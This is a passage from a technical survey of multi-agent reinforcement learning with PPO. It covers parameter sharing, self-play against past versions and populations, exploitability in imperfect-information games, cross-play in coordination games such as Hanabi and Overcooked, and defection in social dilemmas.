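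The proof applies only if all agents receive the same input, so a single network shared by all agents can earn the full reward if each observation includes the agent's number. Separate networks can represent the best policies but may never find them, because when ten agents pick at random, only one episode in 512 earns any reward.

### Shared and separate networks in experiments

On cooperative benchmarks, sharing parameters has usually helped. Yu and colleagues trained MAPPO with shared and with separate parameters on ten StarCraft maps, using six runs each. The table gives median win rates for the seven maps with the largest differences.

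| Map | Agents | Shared networks | Separate networks | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMM2 | 10 | 90.6% | 13.0% | 77.6 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 6 | 88.3% | 11.4% | 76.9 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 8 | 84.4% | 37.8% | 46.6 |
| 5m_vs_6m | 5 | 89.1% | 44.4% | 44.7 |
| 10m_vs_11m | 10 | 96.9% | 78.4% | 18.5 |
| corridor | 6 | 100.0% | 82.2% | 17.8 |
| 3s5z | 8 | 96.9% | 80.4% | 16.5 |

On the other three maps, using separate networks lowered results by at most 6.2 points. Sharing a network helped most on MMM2, even though the team there has three kinds of unit. So agents with different roles don't necessarily need different networks.

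Sharing a network most likely helps because the network trains on every agent's data. Papoudakis and colleagues give the same reason for their own results. They compared shared and separate networks for nine algorithms, and sharing raised the average return in every group of tasks except small matrix games such as the climbing game. The overall averages were too noisy to be conclusive, but sharing clearly helped in several individual tasks, especially those with sparse rewards.

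The amount of data can't be the whole explanation, because 10m_vs_11m has twice as many agents as 5m_vs_6m but a much smaller loss. Separate networks may have needed more training on the difficult maps, and Yu and colleagues don't mention retuning any settings for them. HAPPO's separate networks matched MAPPO's shared ones on three StarCraft maps, so separate networks can learn to win such battles.

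The result was the opposite with simulated robots. Kuba and colleagues ran their HATRPO algorithm with and without parameter sharing on a two-agent task and a six-agent task. Sharing made the results more variable and the final policies worse, and performance dropped more with six agents. HATRPO also did better than IPPO and MAPPO when those methods had separate networks, so its lead over them doesn't come only from avoiding parameter sharing.

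Guo and colleagues provide two versions of IPPO for social dilemmas, one in which all agents share a policy and one in which each agent learns its own. They describe the shared version as faster to train and the separate version as better at keeping agents from all adopting the same convention. Avoiding a single convention could matter in their apple-harvesting environments, where some players may need to guard the apples while others collect them. Their main IPPO training curves come from the shared version, so the curves show copies of one policy learning together.

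### Separate networks that compete

Two competing agents can lose skills without their scores against each other changing much. In *Territory Paint Wars*, Singh (2026) trained two PPO agents with separate networks on a 10×10 grid, where the agent that holds more tiles after 250 steps wins. One agent won 73.5% of its games against an opponent that moved at random after 8,000 training episodes, but only 21.6% after 12,000. Its win rate against its training opponent stayed near 50% because both agents had changed together.

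Singh describes the result as a Nash equilibrium between two narrowly specialised policies, but it can't be one if only wins and losses count. The game is symmetric and has few ties, so a player at equilibrium would win at least about half its games against any opponent, including a random one. Training also rewarded the agents for taking and locking tiles, so they weren't trained purely to win.

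To remedy the collapse, Singh replaced one player's moves with random ones in 20% of the training episodes. The final win rate against the random opponent averaged 77.1% over ten runs, ranging from 55.7% to 93.9%. But the agents had trained against the same opponent used in the test, so the improvement doesn't show that they would cope better with new opponents. The evidence for the collapse comes from a single run, so it's unclear how common such collapses are.

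### How past versions counter circling

Learners in a zero-sum game can cycle through the same policies because each responds only to its opponent's latest policy. In rock-paper-scissors, a player that always switches to the best reply to its own last version goes from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Each version beats the previous one but loses to the one before that.

Suppose instead that each new version is the best reply to an opponent drawn with equal probability from all earlier versions. This is fictitious play, a method from 1951. If the player switches moves whenever two replies are equally good, the first six versions are rock, paper twice, and scissors three times. The next table continues the process, with a win scored as 1 and a loss as −1.

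| Versions so far | Rock, paper, scissors | Best reply's average gain against the mix | Best reply's gain against the newest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 0 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 6 | 1, 2, 3 | 0.17 | 1 |
| 15 | 4, 5, 6 | 0.07 | 1 |

The mix of versions approaches the equilibrium, in which each move has probability one third, but the newest version always plays a single move that an opponent can beat every time. The convergence result for fictitious play likewise applies only to the average of all versions. Training against a pool of stored opponents gives the newest network some protection, because it has to do well against many of them at once, but it doesn't guarantee that the final policy is hard to exploit.

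A pool also makes an agent's environment change more slowly. If a program adds one version to $K$ equally likely opponents, the distribution over opponents shifts by a total variation distance of only $1/(K+1)$. *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) draws one frozen opponent at the start of each episode, so the mix of opponents stays constant until the pool changes.

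### Which past versions should an agent meet?

Training against stored versions requires choosing how often to draw each one. Recent versions are usually stronger, while older ones add variety and test whether the agent can still beat them. *Game-Guided Skill Discovery* sets this balance with one parameter, and higher values favour recent opponents.

*ShuttleArena* (2026), a badminton simulation, changed the mix of opponents during training. Its PPO agent first played mostly against recent versions of itself, and its evaluation scores levelled off after about 3 million time steps. The researchers suspected that it had overfitted to a narrow style of play. For the next 3 million steps, they drew most opponents from a wider range of past versions and kept a few simple scripted players to preserve basic skills.

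Equal sampling can waste training time on opponents that are far too weak or too strong to teach the agent anything, as *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. Prioritised fictitious self-play instead uses past results to sample opponents that the agent finds difficult more often. AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 system for playing StarCraft II, used this method.

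### Does a pool help PPO in practice?

A pool did not help in one recent comparison. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (Patwa, 2026) trained PPO on a four-player card game in which players race to get rid of their cards. The table gives win rates against three kinds of rule-based opponents after 320,000 training games. An average player would win 25% of games.

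| Training opponents | Against random players | Against greedy players | Against the strongest rule-based players |
|---|---|---|---|
| The current policy | 90.1% | 64.8% | 43.5% |
| Stored past versions | 88.7% | 61.6% | 40.6% |
| Only the strongest rule-based player | 83.9% | 55.4% | 37.8% |

Patwa suggests that games against old versions used training time on mistakes the agent no longer needed to learn about. But the lead is small. Each figure comes from 1,000 games with one trained network, so the 2.9-point gap in the last column has a standard error of about 2.2 points, not counting variation between training runs.

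The arrangements also differ in how much data they produce. When the current policy played all four seats, PPO learned from every seat. Against the rule-based player it learned from only one seat, and probably also from only one against past versions. The current-policy agent may therefore have done better because it had up to four times as much experience per game.

The agent trained only against the strongest rule-based player did worst, even when tested against that same player. Patwa attributes this to too little exploration, because a predictable opponent keeps leading the game into the same few situations.

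In a different task, PPO worked only with a training procedure that included a pool. In *Emergent Charging Coordination in Electric Delivery Fleets*, Vales-Alonso and Alcaraz (2026) trained one policy for a fleet of delivery vans. Each van decides for itself when, where and how much to charge, and vans that choose the same station have to queue. The researchers first had all the vans learn at once with a shared PPO network, which failed to train. MAPPO performed worse than the method they finally used.

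Their solution has only one van learn in each episode. All the others run a frozen policy drawn from a pool of past versions. The researchers also first train the network to imitate a simple charging rule. The best resulting policy completed 98.6% of shifts on time across twenty simulated cities, sixteen of which were not used in training. The simple rule completed 73%, and a planner that knew each shift in advance completed 99.5%.

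Vales-Alonso and Alcaraz state that PPO needed the single learner, the imitation and the pool. They observed that without the imitation, early exploration made the policy worse than never charging. They give no result for removing only the pool, so its contribution is unclear. Much of the improvement may come from having a single learner. When the whole fleet was learning, consecutive steps in the data usually belonged to different vans, which made it hard to tell which decision had earned a reward. Following one van removes that problem whether or not its co-players are past versions.

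### Populations with different kinds of opponents

Past versions of one agent tend to resemble each other, so a pool of them may never include some styles of play. A population adds agents with different histories or goals. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses both. The learner faces one of its own past versions in 75% of draws and a policy from a fixed league of 20 in the other 25%. The program saves a version of the learner every 100 iterations, for a total of about 55.

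Four of the league's policies learned only to drive fast laps on an empty track, so they ignore the learner and take aggressive risks around other cars. The other sixteen are snapshots of four PPO agents that trained together with separate networks and learned to race against others. The league's members never change, so they give the learner varied opponents without adding non-stationarity, but someone has to train them first.

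If the members of a population keep learning, each one faces co-players that change every round, as in ordinary IPPO. But each member encounters a wider range of co-players, and training takes more compute as the population grows.

### Can plain self-play match specialised methods?

*Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) tested whether properly tuned PPO could do as well as methods designed for zero-sum games with hidden information. Researchers had long assumed that plain self-play would fail in these games, because good players have to randomise and simple learners tend to cycle through strategies. They had therefore developed methods based on past versions of the agent, populations and other ideas from game theory.

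They measured exploitability, which is the average return of the worst possible opponent when it plays each side in half of the games:

$$\text{expl}(\pi) = \frac{\max_{\pi_1'} J(\pi_1',\pi_2) - \min_{\pi_2'} J(\pi_1,\pi_2')}{2}$$

Here $J$ is player 1's expected return, which is also player 2's loss. Exploitability is 0 at a Nash equilibrium and 1 if the worst-case opponent always wins. It is a better measure than win rates between trained agents, because agents can beat one another in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. But it is hard to compute, so most earlier studies had measured it only in very small games.

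Rudolph and colleagues wrote software that computes it exactly for five larger games: one version of Liar's Dice, and two versions each of tic-tac-toe and the board game Hex in which players can't see their opponent's moves. Each game has between 6 million and 27 million situations that a player can tell apart. They compared seven methods:

- PPO, and two related policy-gradient methods called PPG and MMD. MMD adds a penalty to PPO that limits how far the policy moves per update.
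- NFSP, which learns a best reply to the average of past play.
- PSRO, which builds up a population. Each new member learns a best reply to an equilibrium mix of the existing members.
- ESCHER, a neural-network version of counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR). CFR tracks how much better each action would have done and shifts towards the actions that the player regrets not taking.
- R-NaD, a regularised method that earlier researchers had used for the board game Stratego.

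For each pairing of method and game, the researchers tried 50 random combinations of settings, with three runs each. They then reran the best five combinations ten times each with new random seeds. This made 7,000 runs in total, each lasting 10 million steps.

The three policy-gradient methods, PPO, PPG and MMD, performed roughly equally, and none of the four specialised methods outperformed them. NFSP and R-NaD came close or matched them in a few cases, PSRO was mostly far behind, and ESCHER was never competitive. Direct matches between the trained agents gave a similar ranking.

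The size of the entropy bonus had a large effect. The policy-gradient methods had the lowest average exploitability with entropy coefficients between 0.05 and 0.2, whereas popular PPO programs use defaults between 0 and 0.01. This fits the theory that an entropy bonus damps circling, and may explain why PPO had done badly in earlier comparisons. In Patwa's card game, the win rate against the strongest rule-based players was also highest with a coefficient of 0.05, at 43.5%, compared with 37.1% for 0 and 39.7% for 0.1.

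PPO can match other deep-learning methods without solving these games. The table compares some of the exploitability figures from Rudolph and colleagues. The last two rows show results after 512 iterations for conventional algorithms that store a separate strategy for every situation.

| Method | Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | Abrupt Dark Hex |
|---|---|---|
| MMD | about 0.14 | about 0.20 |
| PSRO, upper limit of the best tenth of settings | 0.79 | 0.75 |
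| Fictitious play with exact best replies | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Discounted CFR | 0.0004 | 0.001 |

The MMD figures are approximate and could understate MMD's true exploitability, but they are still hundreds of times higher than those of discounted CFR. Conventional solvers are far better for games small enough for them to handle. The table also shows that fictitious play converges slowly, even with perfect best replies.

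Several features of the study favour the policy-gradient methods. The default entropy coefficient for these methods came from earlier work on MMD that used some of the same games, while the defaults for NFSP came from a much smaller poker game. NFSP and PSRO also learned their best responses with DQN, so the study doesn't test whether PPO would improve with a pool of past versions. Rudolph and colleagues add that four of their five games are similar, that they tested only the original versions of NFSP and PSRO, and that all the methods might improve with longer training.

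PPO, PPG and MMD used one network for both players, while NFSP and PSRO trained a separate one for each. The results therefore support well-regularised self-play between copies. Two separate PPO networks might do worse, because each would learn from only one player's experience.

Later work has kept the shared network and changed the regularisation. *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) uses two versions of PPO. One pulls the policy towards random play, as an entropy bonus does. The other pulls it towards a policy whose weights are a moving average of the network's past weights, so past versions influence learning without appearing as opponents.

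*GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces VRPO, which had more than 15% lower exploitability than IPPO, MAPPO, MMD and PPG in several games of similar size and used about 5% more computation. Every method used the same learning rates, but settings specific to each algorithm came from the defaults of CleanRL, a popular software library. If those settings included the entropy coefficient, IPPO ran with 0.01 or less, well below the range that worked best for Rudolph and colleagues, and better tuning might have narrowed the gap.

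## Do agents trained together work with unfamiliar partners?

Agents that learn a cooperative task together often don't work with unfamiliar partners, because they can settle on arbitrary conventions that fail with a partner that has learned different ones. For IPPO, the severity of this problem depends heavily on the entropy coefficient and the game.

### How separate runs choose opposite answers

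Suppose two agents each choose left or right without communicating. Both receive 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. If agent 2 chooses left with probability $q$, choosing left earns agent 1 $2q-1$ more on average than choosing right. So when agent 2 chooses left slightly more often than right, agent 1 does better by choosing left, which gives agent 2 more reason to do the same. Chance determines which side they favor at first, and learning strengthens that preference until both agents always choose the same side.

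Suppose that training run A ends on the left and run B ends on the right:

| | Partner from run A | Partner from run B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent from run A | 1 | 0 |
| Agent from run B | 0 | 1 |

Two agents trained in the same run score perfectly together, but a pair with one agent from each run always fails, which is worse than the 0.5 that two random players would average. Training never corrects this, because no agent meets a partner from the other run. This happens whether the agents in each run share a network or learn separately.

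Conventions in larger games can be more elaborate. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a Hanabi agent that hinted a particular colour to tell its partner to discard its first card. An agent from another run of the same method took that hint as an instruction to play its second card.

### The gap between self-play and cross-play

Researchers measure this problem by training the same method several times and mixing the resulting agents. In a two-player game with $S$ training runs, let $J_{ij}$ be the average return when the first player comes from run $i$ and the second from run $j$. Then

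$$\text{SP} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{i} J_{ii}, \qquad \text{XP} = \frac{1}{S(S-1)}\sum_{i\neq j} J_{ij}$$

The gap is the self-play score minus the cross-play score. In the matching game above, it is $1-0=1$. A small gap does not guarantee success, since agents that act at random also have no gap.

Measuring cross-play takes more training runs than one might expect. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, found that cross-play scores tend to form clusters, so a few runs may miss some clusters. A weak run also affects every pair it joins. In one of their configurations, three of the eight runs were noticeably weak, and these were in 18 of the 28 possible pairs. Forkel and colleagues recommend using each run in only one pairing when estimating the standard error, because scores that share a run are not independent.

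### Unfamiliar situations can also cause a gap

An agent can fail with a new partner even when the task requires no shared convention. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a guessing game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Whichever button she presses, the bulb that lights up is odd-numbered for one animal and even-numbered for the other, so Bob can always work out which animal she saw. But Bobs trained in self-play failed with other Alices because they had only learned how to respond to the bulbs their own partner lit. A Bob trained with an Alice that pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with every Alice.

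Gessler and colleagues then tested PPO on the original Overcooked, where two cooks prepare and deliver soup. They trained ten runs on each of five kitchen layouts. In a second version of the training, episodes started from situations that had arisen when agents from different runs played together.

| Layout | Self-play, standard | Cross-play, standard | Self-play, varied starts | Cross-play, varied starts |
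|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Agents from different runs never trained together, but the varied starts removed most of the gap in Forced Coordination and more than half of it in Counter Circuit. Much of the gap in Overcooked therefore came from unfamiliar situations. However, the varied starts gave each run some information about how agents from the other runs behaved, which it wouldn't have about a completely unfamiliar partner.

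### Other-play, an earlier remedy

Other-play, introduced by Hu, Lerer and colleagues, prevents conventions by randomly relabelling equivalent parts of the game for each agent during training. In Hanabi the card colours are interchangeable, so each player sees them shuffled differently, and a convention such as "red means discard" stops working. Other-play raised one existing method's average two-player cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32 out of 25, and a stronger variant's from 17.65 to 22.07. Twenty board-game players also scored higher with an other-play agent (15.75) than with a self-play agent (9.15). The main drawback is that the designer has to know the game's symmetries in advance.

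Agents that differ only in random seed come from the same program, so cross-play between them may be too easy a test. Wolski and colleagues checked this in Yokai, a game in which players keep track of hidden cards as they move. They trained IPPO with other-play in 22 versions that differed in details such as the network, the learning-rate schedule and the number of minibatches. Eleven versions did well enough in self-play to keep. Agents from these versions averaged 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions.

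Different seeds were therefore a reasonable substitute for different implementations, at least for this method and game. All the versions used the same general training method, so the result doesn't extend to humans or to agents trained differently.

### Why a high entropy coefficient removes arbitrary choices

Forkel and colleagues left IPPO's training method unchanged and raised the entropy coefficient, which doesn't require knowing any symmetries. The matching game shows how this works. With exact gradients and an entropy coefficient of $c_2$, the two agents' probabilities of going left, $p$ and $q$, can come to rest only where

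$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{2q-1}{c_2}, \qquad \ln\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{2p-1}{c_2}$$

If one agent slightly favors left, the other responds with a preference about $1/(2c_2)$ times as strong, where $c_2$ is the entropy coefficient. When $c_2$ is below 0.5, the preference grows into a convention, although at 0.4 the agents follow it only 86% of the time. When $c_2$ is above 0.5, the preference fades and both agents choose at random.

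Random choice makes agents from all runs compatible, but it earns only 0.5. High entropy is more useful if the game also has a good option that needs no convention. Forkel and colleagues give this example, in which both agents receive the reward shown:

| | b0 | b1 | b2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a0 | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| a1 | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| a2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Agents trained with a low entropy coefficient settle on one of two conventions, (a0, b0) or (a1, b1). Either convention earns 2 in self-play, but agents with opposite conventions earn −2 when paired. The last action earns 1 with any partner.

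Solving the corresponding equations for this game shows that the conventions disappear once $c_2$ exceeds about 1.1. At $c_2 = 1.2$, each agent picks its last action 44% of the time and each of the others 28% of the time. The agents earn only 0.69 on average because they still act so randomly. If they switch to greedy play after training, always choosing the most probable action, they earn 1 with partners from any run.

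Forkel and colleagues prove a general version for cooperative games:

1. When the entropy coefficient is high enough, the learning process has exactly one rest point and reaches it from any starting policy.
2. Relabelling equivalent actions or observations turns a rest point into another rest point. Since there is only one, relabelling must leave it unchanged, so it can't favour one of two equivalent conventions.
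3. Separate runs therefore end with the same joint policy, and cross-play equals self-play.

The proof assumes a separate softmax policy for every possible history, exact gradients and infinitely small steps. An earlier version of the paper also covered noisy gradients, but Forkel and colleagues found a mistake in that part and now call it a conjecture. The proof also requires that PPO's bonus reward randomness only in the current situation. If agents also received credit for future randomness, they could prefer one of two equivalent conventions because it led to situations with more available actions.

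The theorem guarantees that the policies are compatible, not that they are good.

### The Hanabi results

Forkel and colleagues tested the idea with neural networks in Hanabi. All players in a team shared weights. The main network was an LSTM, a type of recurrent network. A second design, the public-private network, applied its memory only to information that all players could see and processed the other players' hands separately.

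They first tried coefficients from 0.01 to 0.10 in the two-player game, where 0.05 gave the LSTM its best cross-play score. They then trained new runs with 0.05 so that a lucky result in the search could not inflate the final score. For five players they used 0.08. The table gives self-play and cross-play scores under greedy play, with self-play first.

| Players | LSTM, coefficient 0.01 | LSTM, 0.05 (0.08 for five players) | Public-private network, 0.05 (0.08 for five players) | Off-belief learning |
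|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 / 15.45 | 24.48 / 24.45 | 24.49 / 24.46 | 24.35 / 24.30 |
| 3 | 24.76 / 3.57 | 24.48 / 24.28 | 24.66 / 24.55 | 24.48 / 24.47 |
| 4 | 24.59 / 0.31 | 24.34 / 24.10 | 24.55 / 24.30 | not tested |
| 5 | 24.09 / 0.32 | 23.32 / 21.27 | 23.73 / 23.59 | not tested |

With a coefficient of 0.01, self-play scores are excellent for every team size, but cross-play scores fall almost to zero with four or five players. The higher coefficient nearly closes the gap between self-play and cross-play scores and lowers self-play scores only slightly, though the five-player LSTM still loses about two points with unfamiliar partners.

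Off-belief learning is a more specialised method designed to prevent conventions. It trains an agent as if a fixed reference policy had chosen all past actions, so a partner's hint can't acquire a secret meaning. Its scores in the table come from Forkel and colleagues' own version. The best earlier cross-play scores they cite for methods of this type were 24.30 for two players and 23.02 for three, and high-entropy IPPO slightly exceeded both. A two-player run of high-entropy IPPO took more than 40 hours on one graphics processor, compared with more than 240 for off-belief learning.

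Networks without memory needed much higher coefficients than those with memory before their agents became compatible. Forkel and colleagues suggest that agents without memory rely on specialised conventions because they can use only the information in their latest observation.

These figures are based on only a few training runs, four per setting or five for the five-player game. Each agent in a cross-play team comes from a different run, so each four-player cross-play score comes from a single set of four agents, tested in different seating orders.

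The benefit of raising the coefficient is also less certain than it appears from the table. In a separate two-player test, Forkel and colleagues varied $\lambda$, which sets how much the advantage estimates rely on the critic. The table shows the cross-play scores.

| $\lambda$ | Coefficient 0.01 | Coefficient 0.05 | Coefficient 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.58 | 7.94 | 22.13 |
| 0.8 | 14.36 | 16.18 | 24.32 |
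| 0.9 | 22.78 | 24.48 | 24.13 |
| 0.95 | 22.59 | 24.23 | 14.99 |
| 1 | 23.14 | 14.96 | 10.07 |

The main experiments used $\lambda=0.9$. At that value, a coefficient of 0.01 scored 22.78 here but 15.45 in the main results, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The score at 0.05 was almost the same in both sets of runs, so raising the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.05 gained either 1.7 or 9 points, depending on which set is the baseline.

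The choice of $\lambda$ matters because critic errors can also break symmetry. If the critic overvalues one of two equivalent conventions, the policy moves towards it. A higher $\lambda$ reduces this bias, but combining it with a high entropy coefficient lowered both self-play and cross-play scores.

### Games where higher entropy is not enough

Raising entropy also helped in Overcooked, where cross-play scores in some layouts kept improving up to a coefficient of 0.50. It worked less well in Yokai, a benchmark that Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) developed because cross-play scores in Hanabi were already close to perfect. In Yokai, Forkel and colleagues closed the gap between self-play and cross-play scores only with coefficients so high that the agents could no longer learn to play effectively.

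Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, tested high-entropy IPPO in three more games.

In one card game, two agents have to pick the same card out of five. They have seven steps to point at cards before choosing privately. Ordinary IPPO solved the game in self-play but matched no more often than chance in cross-play. Raising the entropy coefficient, even to 100,000, did not bring cross-play above chance.

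This failure is only weak evidence against entropy as a method. Ordinary agents in this game observe only the cards and whether it is time to decide, so they can't see where their partner is pointing. If all five cards are equivalent, two strangers without a shared convention can't expect to match more than a fifth of the time, however they trained. Benintendi and colleagues' own method reached 0.82 in cross-play, but it also showed each agent where its partner's network was attending.

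The other two games are fairer tests because the agents can observe some of what their partner does. In Level-Based Foraging, two agents must reach the same apple and load it together, and several apples may be equally good targets. Ordinary IPPO scored 0.36 in self-play and 0.23 in cross-play. Higher entropy improved both scores and narrowed the gap between them, but did not eliminate it.

The third game was Demo Cook Simple, a layout from OvercookedV2, Gessler and colleagues' harder version of Overcooked. Only one cook can see the recipe, and the other has to infer it from the ingredients its partner uses. Ordinary IPPO scored 168 in self-play and 104 in cross-play. The best cross-play score at any entropy coefficient was 125. The gap between self-play and cross-play closed only at higher coefficients, where the self-play score was much lower.

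Unfamiliar situations probably cause part of the gap between self-play and cross-play scores in this layout. In earlier tests by Gessler and colleagues, starting episodes from varied situations raised the cross-play score from 36 to 112, while the self-play score stayed at about 170.

Whether high entropy works seems to depend on how well agents can do with an unreliable partner. Forkel and colleagues illustrate this with another game about a cat and a dog. Alice sees the animal and can send Bob one of two signals without penalty, show him the animal for a penalty of 3, or end the game for a reward of 1. Bob then receives 10 for a correct guess, loses 10 for a wrong one, or receives 1 if he declines to guess. The signals work only if Alice and Bob share a convention for what they mean, whereas showing the animal works with any competent partner and gives a net reward of 7.

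With an entropy coefficient of 8.3, a Bob who has seen the animal guesses correctly 70% of the time, guesses wrongly 6% of the time and otherwise declines, earning 6.6 on average. Showing the animal is therefore worth $6.6-3=3.6$, which is better than ending the game, and the trained agents learned to show the animal.

If the penalty for showing the animal is 8 instead, showing it is worth $6.6-8=-1.4$, so Alice ends the game. With a reliable Bob, showing it would have earned 2. Under this penalty, showing the animal beats ending the game only if the coefficient is below about 4, but Forkel and colleagues found that agents trained with low entropy fell back on arbitrary signals.

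A high entropy coefficient probably does less harm in Hanabi than in Demo Cook Simple. Hanabi's rules require every hint to be true, so a hint is useful even if the partner sometimes plays badly. In Demo Cook Simple, a cook's choice of ingredient reveals the recipe only if that cook chooses reliably, and a high entropy coefficient makes the choice less reliable.

Agents that act greedily can also choose the wrong action. Suppose two agents receive a reward of 3 for matching on either of two actions, 2 for matching on a third, and 0 otherwise. High-entropy training ranks the third action lowest because it earns the least with a nearly random partner. Agents that haven't trained together would do best if both chose the third action, which would earn them 2. Greedy agents instead choose between the other two actions and match only half the time, for an average reward of 1.5.

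### Do separately trained agents keep their score with a new partner?

LeRoy and Kolb reached a more optimistic conclusion about ordinary IPPO in *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (December 2025). They trained two drones and two observers, each with its own networks. The drones catch moving targets, and an observer that spots a target makes it visible to nearby drones.

LeRoy and Kolb tested the agents with an unfamiliar partner by replacing one policy in each episode with one trained by double DQN, a value-based method. They compared IPPO with rotating-partner training, in which each agent trained with teammates that used different learning algorithms, and with shared PPO, in which the drones shared one policy and the observers another. The table gives mean rewards and standard deviations.

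| Training method | Usual partners | One new partner |
|---|---|---|
| IPPO | 125.06 ± 141.62 | 129.38 ± 153.70 |
| Rotating partners | 153.38 ± 157.39 | 174.52 ± 180.29 |
| Shared PPO | −4.20 ± 24.71 | 6.00 ± 35.93 |

IPPO's mean hardly changed when one partner was new, but every standard deviation in the table is larger than its mean. LeRoy and Kolb don't report how many episodes or training runs the figures cover. If each condition had 100 episodes, the difference between the two IPPO means would have a standard error of about 21 points, and a real loss of 30%, or about 38 points, could easily go unnoticed. For the same reason, the lack of a significant difference between IPPO and rotating partners doesn't show that they are equally good.

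The test was also mild, since three of the four policies were still familiar. There was no comparison with a random or inactive replacement, which would have shown how much the score depends on the replaced partner. The agents may have little opportunity to develop conventions in any case, because the environment itself passes an observer's sightings to the drones.

LeRoy and Kolb suggest that IPPO generalises because an agent can't rely on one partner's habits when its co-players keep changing. This can't be true in general, because both agents in the matching game keep changing and still settle on an arbitrary side. LeRoy and Kolb's shared-PPO agents don't help test the idea either, because they barely learned the task with their usual partners. A stronger test would train many separate IPPO teams and swap agents in the same role between teams, with enough episodes per pairing to detect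 a moderate drop in performance.

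## What do self-interested PPO agents learn in social dilemmas?

In a social dilemma, each agent gains by defecting, but all of them lose if all defect. Self-interested agents, which learn only from their own rewards, usually learn to defect. In longer games, they can defect because PPO fails to find behaviour that would benefit them individually, rather than because their interests conflict.

### One round: the gradient always favours defection

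The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example. Two agents each cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The table shows agent 1's reward.

| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Agent 1 defects | 5 | 1 |

Let agent 1 cooperate with probability $p$ and its co-player with probability $q$. Agent 1's expected reward is

$$u = 3pq + 5(1-p)q + (1-p)(1-q)$$

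and its derivative with respect to $p$ is $-(1+q)$. Cooperating costs agent 1 a reward of 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, which averages to $2q+(1-q)=1+q$. If the policy computes $p$ from a learned number $x$ with the sigmoid function, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial x} = -p(1-p)(1+q)$$

In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, an agent earns more by defecting whatever its co-player does, so both agents learn to defect. With exact gradients and a learning rate of 1, two agents that start out cooperating 50% of the time do so 41% of the time after one update and 33% after two. Each agent's expected reward falls from 2.25 towards 1, although each would earn 3 if both cooperated. More accurate critics can't prevent this, because the exact gradient favours defection.

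### Many rounds: cooperation can pay, but only with a partner that reciprocates

If two agents play each other repeatedly and remember the last round, each can reward cooperation and punish defection. Tit-for-tat, the best-known strategy of this kind, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move.

Since tit-for-tat responds only to its opponent's previous action, a best reply to it must follow one of three patterns. The table gives their discounted returns.

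| Reply to tit-for-tat | Return | $\gamma=0.5$ | $\gamma=2/3$ | $\gamma=0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | $3/(1-\gamma)$ | 6.0 | 9.0 | 300 |
| Always defect | $5+\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ | 6.0 | 7.0 | 104 |
| Alternate, defecting first | $5/(1-\gamma^2)$ | 6.7 | 9.0 | 251 |

Cooperation is a best reply once the discount factor $\gamma$ is at least 2/3. PPO usually uses 0.99, so discounting of future rewards doesn't explain why PPO agents defect.

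The obstacle is that untrained agents don't play tit-for-tat. Suppose that cooperating now makes the co-player more likely to cooperate in the next round, by an amount $r$. The co-player's cooperation is worth 3 more to an agent that cooperates in that round and 4 more to one that defects, or $4-p$ on average. If agent 1's own choices don't depend on the past, cooperating therefore pays only if

$$\gamma\, r\,(4-p) > 1+q$$

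With tit-for-tat and full cooperation, $p$, $q$ and $r$ all equal 1, so the threshold is again 2/3. When both agents cooperate half the time and $\gamma=0.99$, $r$ must exceed 0.43. A newly initialised network chooses actions with nearly the same probabilities in every situation, so its $r$ is close to zero. Each agent therefore learns to defect before its co-player has learned to reciprocate. As cooperation becomes rarer, the agents also get fewer chances to learn how to respond to it.

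*Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) analysed this process in a simpler version of the game, where cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by $c$ and raises the other player's by $b$. An agent then gains from cooperating exactly when its co-player's $r$ exceeds $c/b$. In the main simulations, $c/b$ was one half and 2,500 learners started with random strategies. If agents draw their probabilities of cooperating after cooperation and after defection uniformly at random, only one in eight reciprocates strongly enough at that ratio for its co-player to gain from cooperating.

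When all agents had the same learning rate, they all ended up always defecting. They quickly stopped cooperating after a defection, which left few chances to cooperate after cooperation. For most agents, the gradient on cooperating after cooperation therefore became roughly a thousand times smaller than the gradient on cooperating after a defection. The agents followed exact gradients against the entire population, so the result reflects their incentives rather than PPO's sampling errors.

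Equilibria with cooperation do exist in the repeated game, but self-interested learners rarely reach them, as *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) notes.

### Dilemmas in space and time

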